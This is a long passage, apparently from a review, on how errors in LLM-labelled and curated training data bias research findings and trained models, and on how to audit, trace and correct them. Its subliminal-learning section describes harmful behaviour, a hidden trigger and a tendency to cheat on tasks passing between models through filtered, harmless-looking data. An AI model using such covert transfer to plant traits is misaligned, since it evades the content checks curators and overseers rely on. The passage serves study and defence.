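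The largest study of the problem is *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to "p-hacking", which means trying out analyses until one gives a significant result. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as recognising a tweet's political stance, with 18 LLMs and several prompts for each task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses in 1.4 million regressions. One hypothesis, for example, was that one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than another's. They then compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

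Conclusions drawn from the models' labels were wrong in about 31% of cases for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. GPT-4o found an effect in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show an effect, it missed the effect in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in another 4%. Labels assigned at random led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time, so the smallest models were barely better than chance.

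Even models with an F1 above 93% led to wrong conclusions half the time on some tasks. Results were also easy to manipulate through the choice of prompt and model. For 94% of the hypotheses without an effect, at least one combination produced a statistically significant result.

These rates are for models from 2025 or earlier, but Yue's result with a much newer model suggests that better models have not made the problem go away. A small change in a borderline result could count as an error, because a conclusion was counted as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual significance threshold, p = 0.05, from the conclusion based on human labels. Errors were most common near that threshold. The conclusions from human labels were treated as the truth, but they were themselves based on samples.

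Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies. With only 100 random human labels, false findings fell to around 10%. Adding LLM labels without a correction raised them to between 30% and 38%. DSL and a related method reduced them again, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than the uncorrected mixture. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, at about 20%.

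Wang and Li, by contrast, found that DSL beat human labels alone, but they measured how far the estimates were from the truth, while Baumann and colleagues counted how often a result crossed the significance threshold. The newer models in Wang and Li's study may also have helped DSL.

### Reading both the flagged and the unflagged cases

Farahat's study of job advertisements, published in November 2026, shows that a team can miss errors by auditing only the cases that a model flags. Farahat wanted to estimate how much more remote jobs pay, and used the seven-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, which flagged 2,450 advertisements as remote. About 95% of these flags were right according to the advertisements' text, and most teams would have ended the audit there.

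But employers had marked 4,787 of the jobs as remote in a separate field, and the model had missed 55% of them. These misses made up only 8% of the unflagged advertisements, and they were systematic. The model recognised remote jobs when a short advertisement mentioned remote work at the top, and missed them when a long one mentioned it once. Longer advertisements were for better-paid jobs, and the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones the model recognised.

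Farahat then changed the labels to see which errors mattered, treating the employers' field as correct.

| Labels used | Estimated extra pay for remote jobs |
|---|---|
| Employers' field | 16% |
| The model's labels | 9% |
| The model's labels without the false positives | 8% |
| The model's labels without the misses | 17% |
| As many misses in each group of similar jobs, but chosen at random | 14% |

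The misses caused the whole bias, and about two thirds of it came from which jobs the model missed, not from how many.

The remedy was an audit of 650 advertisements, stratified by how likely the model was to flag that kind of job and by whether it had flagged the advertisement. Applying the PPI correction within each group of similar jobs raised the estimate to about 15%. The interval was still wide, from about 8% to 21%. Labelling more advertisements with the model would not narrow it much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the audit.

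The audit also revealed an alternative to a correction. About half of the missed advertisements did not mention the working arrangement, so no model could have found it in the text. Many of these gave their location only as "United States", which almost always meant a remote job. A rule based on this raised recall from 45% to 72%.

Misses will not be the main source of bias in every dataset. Farahat shows mathematically that when a category is rare and the errors are random, false positives usually do more harm. In an earlier study, Battaglia and colleagues drew 1,000 job advertisements at random and read only the 26 that a classifier had flagged as remote. Nine of the 26 were not remote jobs. These false positives may well have been the main problem, but nobody read the other 974 advertisements, so the number of misses is unknown. In Farahat's data, the first 350 audited advertisements were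 enough to show that misses caused most of the bias.

### When the auditors are wrong

All these methods treat the auditor's answer as correct. If p is the true error rate, s the chance that an auditor notices a wrong record and f the chance that the auditor rejects a correct one, the audit will on average report an error rate of

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose 1% of the records are wrong, and the auditor notices 90% of the errors (s) but also rejects 2% of the correct records (f). The reported error rate (q) is then 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported errors are actually correct records. A larger sample does not fix this. If the team knows s and f, it can calculate the true error rate as p = (q − f)/(s − f). It is often simpler to have a second person check every reported error, since there are few of them, and a random share of the records that the first auditor accepted.

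Auditors can also disagree about definitions. Farahat had a language model and a person read the same job advertisements, and they agreed on only 67 to 73% of them. Most of the disagreements were about what counts as remote, for instance when a job allows some days at home, and a written rule settled them. Results based on crowd ratings can also change with the number of raters. When Yue labeled each comment by a vote of all its raters, toxic comments were 2.4 times as likely as others to receive a toxic reply, but with one rater per comment they were only 1.6 times as likely.

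The reference data may also be wrong. Of the advertisements that Farahat's model seemed to have flagged by mistake, 86% described remote jobs in their text, but the employer had not filled in the remote-work field. A team that used this field as its gold standard would have counted the employers' omissions as model errors.

What auditors see can influence their decisions. When a person checked Farahat's first 200 advertisements with the salary visible, their decisions about which jobs were remote followed pay about three times as closely as when they reread the advertisements with the salary hidden. The sample is small, and Farahat calls the difference suggestive. The language model showed no such effect. Hiding information can also remove evidence that auditors need. An early version of the audit sheets left out every sentence that mentioned pay, and in 6 to 12% of cases this also removed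 the statement that the job was remote.

A more common problem in curation is that auditors see the model's answer, because correcting a draft is faster than starting from a blank form. An auditor who accepts 30% of the wrong answers will report an error rate of 3.5% when the true rate is 5%. Farahat's readers therefore did not see the model's label, or whether an advertisement came from the flagged or the unflagged group. A team that cannot hide the model's label for every record can hide it for a random part of the audit sample and compare that part's error rate with the rest.

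A language model can do much of the reading if people check a random sample of its decisions. Farahat's human reader checked 38 advertisements that the model had classified as on-site or unclear, and found no remote jobs among them. By the rule of three, the model could still have missed a remote job in up to 8% of such cases.

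## What wrong records do to the model trained on them

An audit estimates how many records are wrong, but not how much those records affect a model trained on them. Training can average out thousands of small random errors, but it is much less effective against a few very large errors or one mistake that repeats in the same direction.

### One large error against thousands of correct records

Developers often train a model that predicts numbers by minimising the squared loss,

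L = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the stored value in record i and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. Manoj and colleagues work with base-10 logarithms, so a stored value that is too high by a factor of 1,000 misses a good prediction by 3 and adds 9 to the loss. A correct record in their artificial benchmark misses by about 0.043, the normal scatter between measurements, and adds only 0.0019. One unit error therefore adds as much to the loss as about 5,000 correct records.

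The wrong record affects the model less than its squared loss suggests, because training follows the gradient of the loss, which grows with the miss rather than its square. Measured by gradient, the wrong record counts as much as about 70 correct ones (3/0.043).

One wrong value can still shift a prediction a lot when few papers report the quantity. Suppose five papers report the same quantity and one value is 1,000 times too high. The prediction with the lowest squared loss is the mean of the base-10 logarithms, which is too high by 3/5 = 0.6, or a factor of about four. With 100 papers, the same error would shift the prediction by only about 7%.

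A robust loss limits the influence of any single record. If the model minimises the absolute error instead of the squared error, the best prediction is the median of the five papers' values, which one wrong value hardly moves. But a robust loss also limits the influence of values that are correct but unusual. It offers little protection when a material has only one report, because a flexible model can memorise the wrong value and then mispredict similar materials.

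### Training with and without cleaning

In the benchmark described earlier, Manoj and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees on data with a 15% error rate, then compared its predictions for new materials with the true values. The errors in the table are in decades, where one decade is a factor of ten.

| Training data and method | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Error-free data | 0.132 |
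| All records, squared loss | 0.175 |
| One median value per material | 0.171 |
| All records, robust loss | 0.153 |
| Suspicious records given less weight | 0.140 |
| Records cleaned by the combined checks | 0.136 |

The wrong records raised the prediction error by 32%, so a typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.50 instead of 1.36. Cleaning removed nearly all of this damage, although it missed about a fifth of the errors. Taking the median for each material barely helped because just over half of the materials had only one report. The robust loss undid half of the damage at a 15% error rate but almost none at 30%.

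When the data contained no errors, the cleaning checks still removed some correct records, and the prediction error rose slightly, from 0.132 to 0.139.

The artificial materials were easier to predict than real ones, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of the cleaning step. But the team saw an effect in the same direction in its real electro-optic data. A model trained with the usual comparison of values between papers had a 46% lower error than a constant guess, compared with 37% lower without that comparison.

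### Why a search for the best material finds errors first

Average error understates the problem for anyone who uses the data to look for exceptional materials. Suppose a database has 1,000 records with true values between 1 and 100, and a unit error has multiplied ten of them by 1,000. Those ten now lie between 1,000 and 100,000, so the ten highest values in the database are all wrong even though 99% of its records are correct.

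In the benchmark, errors made up 89% of the twenty largest values when 15% of the records were wrong, and 39% when 5% were. Cleaning reduced the 89% to 1%. Lu's superconductor database has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its highest values for both copper-based and iron-based superconductors are wrong.

Training a model and then searching its predictions doesn't avoid this. The model has learned from the inflated values, so it also predicts high values for similar materials, and the search moves towards them. Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If a unit error makes an excellent material look ordinary, the search passes over it and nobody has a reason to check the record.

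Strict checks can also remove real discoveries, so when exceptional values are likely, Manoj and colleagues consider it safer to reduce the weight of suspicious records than to delete them. Before starting laboratory work, a team can also read the source of each top candidate, which takes little time for a list of twenty.

### Random errors and repeated confusions

Many training records contain a label rather than a number, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. A label can't be off by a factor of 1,000 as a number can, so the effect of wrong labels on the model depends mostly on whether they are wrong in the same way.

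Suppose there are 12 possible labels and 40% of the records are wrong. If the errors are random, the correct label still appears on 60% of similar messages, and each wrong one on less than 4%. If every error instead confuses "login" with "password", a single wrong label appears on the other 40%. A model that is trained on 25 similar messages and learns the most common label will almost never learn a wrong one when the errors are random, but will do so about 15% of the time when the same confusion repeats. If the confusion affects more than half of the messages, adding data makes the model more likely to learn the wrong label.

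Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested how wrong labels affect Laya, a small model that picks one of several options for a message. An LLM wrote and labelled the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test items. The researchers replaced some training labels with either a random wrong option or the option Laya most often confused with the right answer.

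| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | 71.2% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | 53.8% |
| 20%, with the confusable option | 79.4% | 72.2% |

At the same 20% rate, repeated confusions lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and random errors lowered it by 3.4. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with 20% random errors was equivalent to about 1,100 clean examples, and the set with repeated confusions to only about 450. Random errors at that rate did more harm when the dataset was half the size, lowering accuracy by 5.6 points.

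Confidence fell before accuracy did. If a fifth of the labels on similar messages are wrong, a model that learns how often each label occurs will give the right option a probability of about 80%, even when it always picks that option. Laya's training also adjusts its confidence using some of the same faulty labels, which may have added to the drop. A team that sees confidence fall after adding a new batch of labels should check the batch, even if accuracy looks stable.

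Each result with replaced labels comes from a single training run. The 10% result, for example, is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. The confusable options also came from Laya's behaviour on the test items, which may exaggerate their effect.

Real labelling errors seem to fall between random errors and repeated confusions. A second LLM disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In the 33 disagreements about questions with several named options, it chose the confusable option 11 to 16 times, depending on how the researchers defined that option. Khan and Misri estimate that a 3.5% error rate causes a loss of 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 points if they are repeated confusions.

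### How a model inherits its labeller's mistakes

When an LLM labels all the training data, the LLM's accuracy can limit how accurate a model trained on those labels becomes. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) compared an LLM with smaller models trained on either the LLM's labels or clean ones. The task was to find names in text and sort them into types such as people, places or diseases. The table gives F1 scores on clean test data.

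| Dataset | LLM | Small model, LLM labels | Small model, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (18 types of name) | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The small models scored close to the LLM that had labelled their data, and 9 to 17 points below what they could reach with clean labels.

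The LLMs' errors differed greatly between datasets and prompts. In BC5CDR, 49 to 63% of them were missed names and fewer than 1% were wrong types. In NoiseBench, half of the errors with one prompt were wrong types, while the most common error with another prompt was marking a name that was not there (43%). When a record leaves a name unmarked, the model learns to skip similar names, because training treats every unmarked word as an example of "not a name".

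Standard robust losses changed the average F1 by less than one point on every dataset. Merdjanovska and colleagues gained 0.8 to 2.0 points with losses that ignore doubtful labels of one error type. In nine of 12 label sets, the best of these losses targeted the LLM's most frequent type of error. Ignoring several error types at once removed too much correct data.

When the researchers used the clean labels to find and ignore every wrong label, the model did almost as well as one trained on clean data. Most of the drop in performance therefore comes from wrong labels that the training process can't recognise. Even a small hand-checked sample can help, because it shows which type of error is most common.

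### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could in principle find every error described so far by comparing the record with its source. In subliminal learning, however, a model picks up a trait of the model that wrote its training data, even though the data has no visible connection to the trait.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers, then used the rest to fine-tune (further train) an existing "student" model. The student had never seen the instruction about owls, but it named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the training. Students of a teacher that had not been given the instruction showed no such change.

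More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure computer code, which is known to make models give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The teacher then solved school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of harmful content, so a curator checking each one would have found nothing wrong. About 8% of the answers that a student trained on these solutions gave to neutral questions were harmful, compared with less than 1% for the control students.

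#### When it happens

In these experiments, traits passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same base model or from very similar ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point, but most other pairs of different models did not. The data also had no effect when the researchers put it in the student's prompt instead of training the student on it.

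Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain the first condition. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same internal weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ_T, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's output under a squared loss, its weights move by

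Δ_S = αJᵀJΔ_T

where α is the step size. The two movements then satisfy

Δ_T · Δ_S = α‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and almost always moves partly along with it. This is true whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different weights, they have different values of J and the argument no longer works.

The theorem covers a single small training step and a teacher whose weights have changed, but many of the experiments used a prompted teacher and long training. For prompted teachers, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that the student learns a single direction in its internal activity that imitates the effect of the teacher's prompt. Removing that direction removes nearly all of the trait.

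#### A dispute about how fragile it is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that the effect depends on a particular training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, and the add-on's rank sets its size. The researchers found the strongest effect at medium ranks and none when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in 13% with no system prompt.

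In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, which was too low for the smallest add-ons. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that had all its weights trained. But with 500,000 different sequences, full training also transferred the trait strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective than adding new examples.

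Feng and colleagues suggest that a general liking for cats is a simpler change to the model than memorising thousands of sequences. Anything that favours simple changes, including more data, would then strengthen the effect. They also found weak transfer between different base models.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that better letter counting, a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat on tasks can pass from one model to another, but that the result is sensitive to the exact set-up. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that a topic often transfers without the teacher's opinion of it. Students of a teacher that hated cats named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model.

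#### What this means for inspecting data

Reading or filtering records by content can't rule out this kind of transfer. The outcome also depends on the training method, since the same number sequences had almost no effect under one method and a strong effect under another. Feng and colleagues therefore conclude that an audit of synthetic data has to consider how people will use the data.

A model can pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In one experiment, an owl-loving model scored pairs of existing answers by how much its preference for owls raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Student models trained on the highest-scoring pairs also came to prefer owls. Filters that choose training text could in principle have the same effect, although, unlike ordinary quality filters, this selection rule was designed to transfer a trait.

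Tracking where records came from is more useful here than inspecting them. If a team knows which model wrote or selected each record, it can avoid training a student on data from a teacher with the same base model, or at least test for the teacher's known faults afterwards. Using a different base model is not a complete defence. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can still pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions instead of continuing number sequences. In that case, the teacher's answers seem to contain faint traces of the trait that a reader can often find.

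Another option is to examine the trained student. Amjith and colleagues could identify the trait of nearly every student from the changes in its weights, without access to the training data.

The number experiments are an extreme case, because all the data came from one teacher with a deliberately strong trait. They don't show how much of a trait a model would pick up if such data made up a small part of a mixed corpus.

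### Errors in the test data

Damage from wrong records can go unnoticed if the test data comes from the same database. In the benchmark of Manoj and colleagues, cleaning the training data reduced the true prediction error by 22%, from 0.175 to 0.136. When the team tested the same two models on uncleaned records, the errors appeared to be 0.319 and 0.269, a reduction of only 16%. The results also varied three to five times as much between repetitions, which makes a real improvement harder to distinguish from chance.

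When training and test labels share mistakes, a less accurate model can rank above a more accurate one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test labels are wrong. A model that answers every item correctly scores 95%, while one that has learned the labeller's mistakes, and makes no others, scores 100%. This can happen whenever the same LLM labels both the training and the test data.

ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, seems to have a mild form of this problem, although people rather than models labelled it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). A third of the images showed objects from several classes, but the original dataset allowed only one label per image.

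With the new labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's original labels, stayed at about 91%. Part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from a more lenient rule, because any correct label now counts. But the new labels also changed which model scored higher on some images. On images with one correct label that matched the original, EVA-02 beat GPT-5.4 by 97% to 81%. Where the original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 was ahead by 46% to 36%. These results are consistent with EVA-02 having learned some of the original labellers' mistakes.

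Volkov and colleagues also examined six test sets that use ImageNet's classes with other images. Among images on which GPT-5.4 and another model agreed, the official label differed from the models' answer 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as it did on comparable ImageNet images. They estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNet-V2 and at least 2,861 of the 50,889 in ImageNet-Sketch are wrong. These minimums assume that the two models make shared mistakes as often on the test sets as on ImageNet. That is doubtful for sketches, which models find harder to recognise, so some of the apparent label errors may be the models' own.

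A team with a limited budget should therefore check its test set first. The test set is usually much smaller than the training set, and until it has been checked, the team can't tell whether cleaning the training set has helped.

### When training absorbs the noise

There is also good evidence that models can tolerate many wrong labels. Khan and Misri cite experiments by Rolnick and colleagues in which image classifiers, given enough data, still learned when wrong labels outnumbered correct ones. They learned even when the wrong labels tended to come from classes similar to the correct one. As the example with 12 labels shows, a correct label can be in the minority overall and still be more common than any single wrong one.

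Earlier training also helps. With random errors in 40% of the labels, Laya lost 8.7 points, while a simple word-counting classifier trained on the same labels lost 19.5. In Mohri's experiments on text corpora, poor pages stopped hurting larger models after enough training. But those experiments measured general performance, and a model can improve on average while still learning a false statement that many pages repeat.

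Mixing labels from different sources can make a repeated confusion more like random noise. Suppose one labeller calls 20% of login questions "password" and another calls 20% of them "billing". If each labels half of the data, each wrong label appears on 10% of the questions and the correct label on 80%. This doesn't help if both labellers make the same mistake, as models often do.

These results apply when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one for each kind of input, and when there are enough examples of each kind. They also concern average accuracy, so they offer little reassurance when a material has only one report or when the goal is to find the highest value. With subliminal learning, more data from the same teacher can make the problem worse, because each new example strengthens the trait instead of diluting it.

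## How errors spread between datasets and why corrections do not follow

Wrong labels do limited damage when most similar records are right. Copying weakens that protection by putting the same mistake into several datasets. Suppose database B copies a label from database A, a paper quotes B, and an LLM then extracts the label from the paper into database C. The three databases agree, but all rely on one entry in A. If A's curators later correct that entry, the label stays wrong in B, C and the paper until someone finds and changes it there too.

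### Copied errors in protein databases

Biologists had this problem long before language models. Sequencing a gene is much faster than establishing by experiment what its protein does, so a protein's label in a database is usually copied from a similar protein with a known function. This often works, but a small difference between two enzymes can mean that they speed up different reactions. A copied label can also be copied again to other proteins.

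*Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) describes how a new sequence submitted to the public archive GenBank can lead to protein records in several other databases. Some of those records then help to define protein families, which programs use to label new sequences. An error can therefore return to the database where it began.

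Gilks and Audit studied these chains with a probabilistic model, first published in 2002 and later applied to databases arranged in a hierarchy. A much simpler model shows why the errors accumulate. Suppose a share a of new records get their labels from experiments, which are always right. The others copy the label of a random existing record, and each copy has a chance c of introducing an error even if the source is right. If a share f of the database is already wrong, the next record is wrong with probability

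(1 − a)(f + (1 − f)c)

The database stops getting worse when this probability equals f, which happens at

f = (1 − a)c / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − c))

With c at 5%, the final error rate is about 5% if half of the new labels come from experiments, 31% if a tenth do, and 83% if a hundredth do. The database approaches these rates slowly. If a tenth of the new labels come from experiments, a database that started without errors would have errors in about 20% of its labels after growing a thousandfold.

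In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) checked 7,255 records from four databases against experimental findings on 37 enzyme families. Swiss-Prot, which human curators review, had almost no errors in most families. In the other three databases, which relied mainly on automatic labelling, average error rates ranged from a few per cent to over 60%, depending on the group of enzymes. In one of these, NR, about 40% of the sequences submitted in 2005 were mislabelled, compared with almost none of those submitted in 1993.

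They also found signs of copying. One protein was labeled as the enzyme mandelate racemase but closely matched a different enzyme, and 11 very similar proteins had the same wrong label. The records do not show where the labels came from, so copying is only the likely explanation. A repeated spelling mistake is clearer evidence. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* describes 99 protein entries with the word "Putaitve" instead of "Putative", 62 of them in eight groups of similar proteins.

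Schnoes and colleagues chose enzymes whose close relatives catalyse different reactions, which makes copying labels riskier than usual, so the 40% figure does not apply to proteins in general. In 85% of the errors, the label was more specific than the evidence supported. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* notes that the broad function was right in most cases.

When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the mislabeled records in NR, 107 still had the same label, three had a corrected one and one no longer had a label. NR is partly an archive of what researchers submitted, so its staff usually cannot correct a label themselves. In one case, a soybean protein was still labeled as the wrong enzyme in both NR and Swiss-Prot, even though researchers had already shown by experiment that it was not that enzyme.

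### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist, though scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory method. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist reported the phrase in a published paper in November 2022. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) reports that Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase by April 2025.

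There are two explanations for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", and both may be right. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" appears directly across from "electron microscopy", so software that reads straight across the page would join them. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, suggested this possibility, and Snoswell and colleagues also trace the phrase to scans of old papers. The other explanation is a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Two papers from Iran used the phrase in 2017 and 2019. A later correction to another paper replaced it with "scanning electron microscopy", which fits this explanation.

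The evidence that language models learned the phrase is stronger. Snoswell and colleagues gave models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The team compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source, but OpenAI does not publish the data needed to confirm this.

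Models may then have put the phrase back into papers, but this is less certain. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, as AI writing tools spread, but the timing doesn't show that a model wrote any particular paper. Authors could have copied the phrase from each other or repeated the translation error. Most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran, which fits either explanation.

Publishers were slow to correct the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Elsevier first defended it as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and only later issued a correction. Deleting every page with the phrase from a training corpus would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. This error is easy to find because the phrase is odd enough to search for, but a wrong temperature that spread the same way would look like any other number.

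### Official corrections in training data

Official corrections allow a more systematic test, because an authority has published both the wrong version and the right one. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched public training datasets for three kinds of corrected material: European Union laws with corrigenda, which state how to read a faulty passage; Internet standards for which the editors have published verified errata; and papers that journals have retracted.

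Gracia preregistered the study, writing down the methods and predictions before running each step. Timestamps in the Bitcoin blockchain prove this for four steps, but for three others the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results.

| What Gracia counted | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors in EU acts that a legal training dataset still contains | 1,989 of 2,082 (95.5%) | The first search rule failed its accuracy check, so Gracia changed it |
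| Corrected EU errors repeated on web pages in a training corpus | At least 124 of 1,764 (7.0%) | A further check lowered the count to about 116 |
| Verified errors in Internet standards repeated on such pages | 60 of 2,321 (2.6%) | Only 2 remain under a stricter rule about dates |
| Retracted papers in peS2o, a scientific training corpus | About 12,200 of 38,422 (32%) | The first accuracy check of the matching failed |
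| Retracted papers cited a year or more after retraction | 212 of 397 (53%) | An attempt to establish how the citing papers used them failed its check |

The 95.5% figure arises because the legal dataset contains the acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda in the parts checked. The EU leaves the original publication unchanged when it issues a corrigendum, so an exact copy of the original keeps the error and passes a verbatim check.

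Many of these errors are minor. In a random sample of 100, Gracia classified 46 as serious because the correction changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding changes of scope, which are the most debatable, 20 remain. In one of these, the French text of a directive says certain records must be kept for at least one year, when the correct period is two.

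In the scientific corpus, 79% of the retracted papers had no mention of the retraction. Of the retraction notices, 27% cite errors or unreliable results. Some cite plagiarism or duplicate publication, which doesn't necessarily mean the paper is wrong. The missing information was easy to obtain, since OpenAlex, the open catalogue of papers, marked 392 of the 397 papers in the citation test as retracted.

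#### What the models answered

Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors that had since been corrected, without giving them any documents. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to Qwen3 235B and did not include the leading models of late 2026. Of 295 answers, 57 gave the erroneous version, 70 the corrected one and 168 neither. Only one answer was an admission of ignorance.

The erroneous version made up 45% of the answers that committed to one version, but 19% of all answers. With so few questions, the true value of the 45% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The test also had no comparison questions about passages that nobody had corrected, so it can't separate the effect of outdated text from general ignorance of EU law.

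When the models saw both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. When each passage was dated and labeled as the original or the corrigendum, these four chose correctly 99 to 100% of the time. The label nearly gives the answer away, but the result shows that models can use a correction in the prompt. Labels in training data might not work as well.

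Gracia also tested whether the legal dataset was responsible for such errors. Gracia predicted that a model trained on a collection containing the dataset would prefer the erroneous passages at least five percentage points more often than the model it was built from. The trained model preferred them in 53.0% of pairs and the original model in 54.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the errors are in the data, but not that they caused the models' answers.

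#### How far to trust the study

Six accuracy checks failed. Two of the failures made Gracia abandon a planned estimate of how often the EU errors circulate on the web and count confirmed cases instead. A single AI model, Claude, did nearly all the reading and judging, and checked its own work through further readings. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review the severity ratings but instead used ChatGPT and Gemini, which could see Claude's ratings. A law student checked only some examples.

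Gracia also has a commercial interest in the subject, as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measuring instrument used in the study and has applied for patents. The data and scripts are public, so others can repeat the text searches. This makes the counts from the datasets easier to trust than the severity ratings or the judgements of model answers.

### Finding the copies and marking the correction

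Repair begins with finding every record that depends on the error, which is possible only if provenance was stored from the start. For each record, a team needs:

- the source, with its identifier and version
- the passage or entry that supports the value
- every later change, with the program, model and settings that made it
- the kind of evidence, such as an experiment, a calculation or a copied label
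- the status, such as current, corrected or withdrawn

Schnoes and colleagues recommend marking function labels with short codes that show the kind of evidence behind them. A user can then select only experimentally tested functions, and a pipeline can avoid copying a label that was itself copied.

Some curation software now keeps much of this information automatically. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe CuratorKIT, a software library for preparing training data. Each step adds its name, version, time and a fingerprint of its settings to the record's history, and no later step can alter that entry. A rejected record goes into a separate file with the reason and the step responsible, for instance a failed hallucination check with a score of 0.42. The developers treat any record that disappears without a recorded reason as a bug. Every run also counts the records at each stage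 and produces checksums that reveal later changes to the files.

Such a log gives auditors the rejected records they need to estimate omissions, but it doesn't show whether a rejection was right. A fingerprint of the settings is also of little use unless the team keeps the settings themselves. The log covers only one pipeline's run, so later corrections to a source document will not appear in it.

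Provenance links normally lead from a copy back to its source, but a correction has to go from the source to its copies. A team can build an index that lists all known copies of each record, but a missing link can also hide every later copy made from the unlinked one. Suppose three datasets copy a wrong record, three more copy it from each of those, and three more copy it from each of those nine. There are now 40 wrong records, including the original. If each copy has an 80% chance of naming its source, following the links from the original will find about 23 of the 40 on average.

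A search may find other copies of an error by matching the same wording, the same unusual value or, for proteins, a similar sequence with the same label. These matches are only possible copies, because another group may have obtained the same value independently.

The wrong record should stay in the database, marked as withdrawn. If a curator deletes it, an automated pipeline may read the same paper again and put it back. If a curator overwrites it, people who used the old release can't tell what they trained on. Keeping the old value with the date, the reason and a link to the new value avoids both problems. Maintainers of datasets that copied the record can then check their entries against a list of changes instead of the whole database.

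Gracia proposes giving training documents a similar field that points to the corrigendum, erratum or retraction notice. Dataset builders could then drop the old text, replace it or flag it. The publishers already provide this information in machine-readable form, so the main remaining work is to connect it to the datasets and keep it up to date.

### Repairing records from the original papers

When no corrected version of a record exists, someone has to work out what it should have been. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025) automated this in *LitMOF* for metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals that can capture gases. They cite an analysis by White and colleagues in which 51% of the entries in 14 MOF databases broke basic rules of chemical bonding. Existing checks could identify many invalid structures but could not repair them.

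LitMOF is a group of LLM agents that compares each database entry with the paper that first reported the crystal. One agent reads the chemical formula in the paper, and another works out which molecules the smallest repeating unit should contain. A third compares these molecules with the stored structure and corrects missing hydrogen atoms, wrong bonds or duplicated parts.

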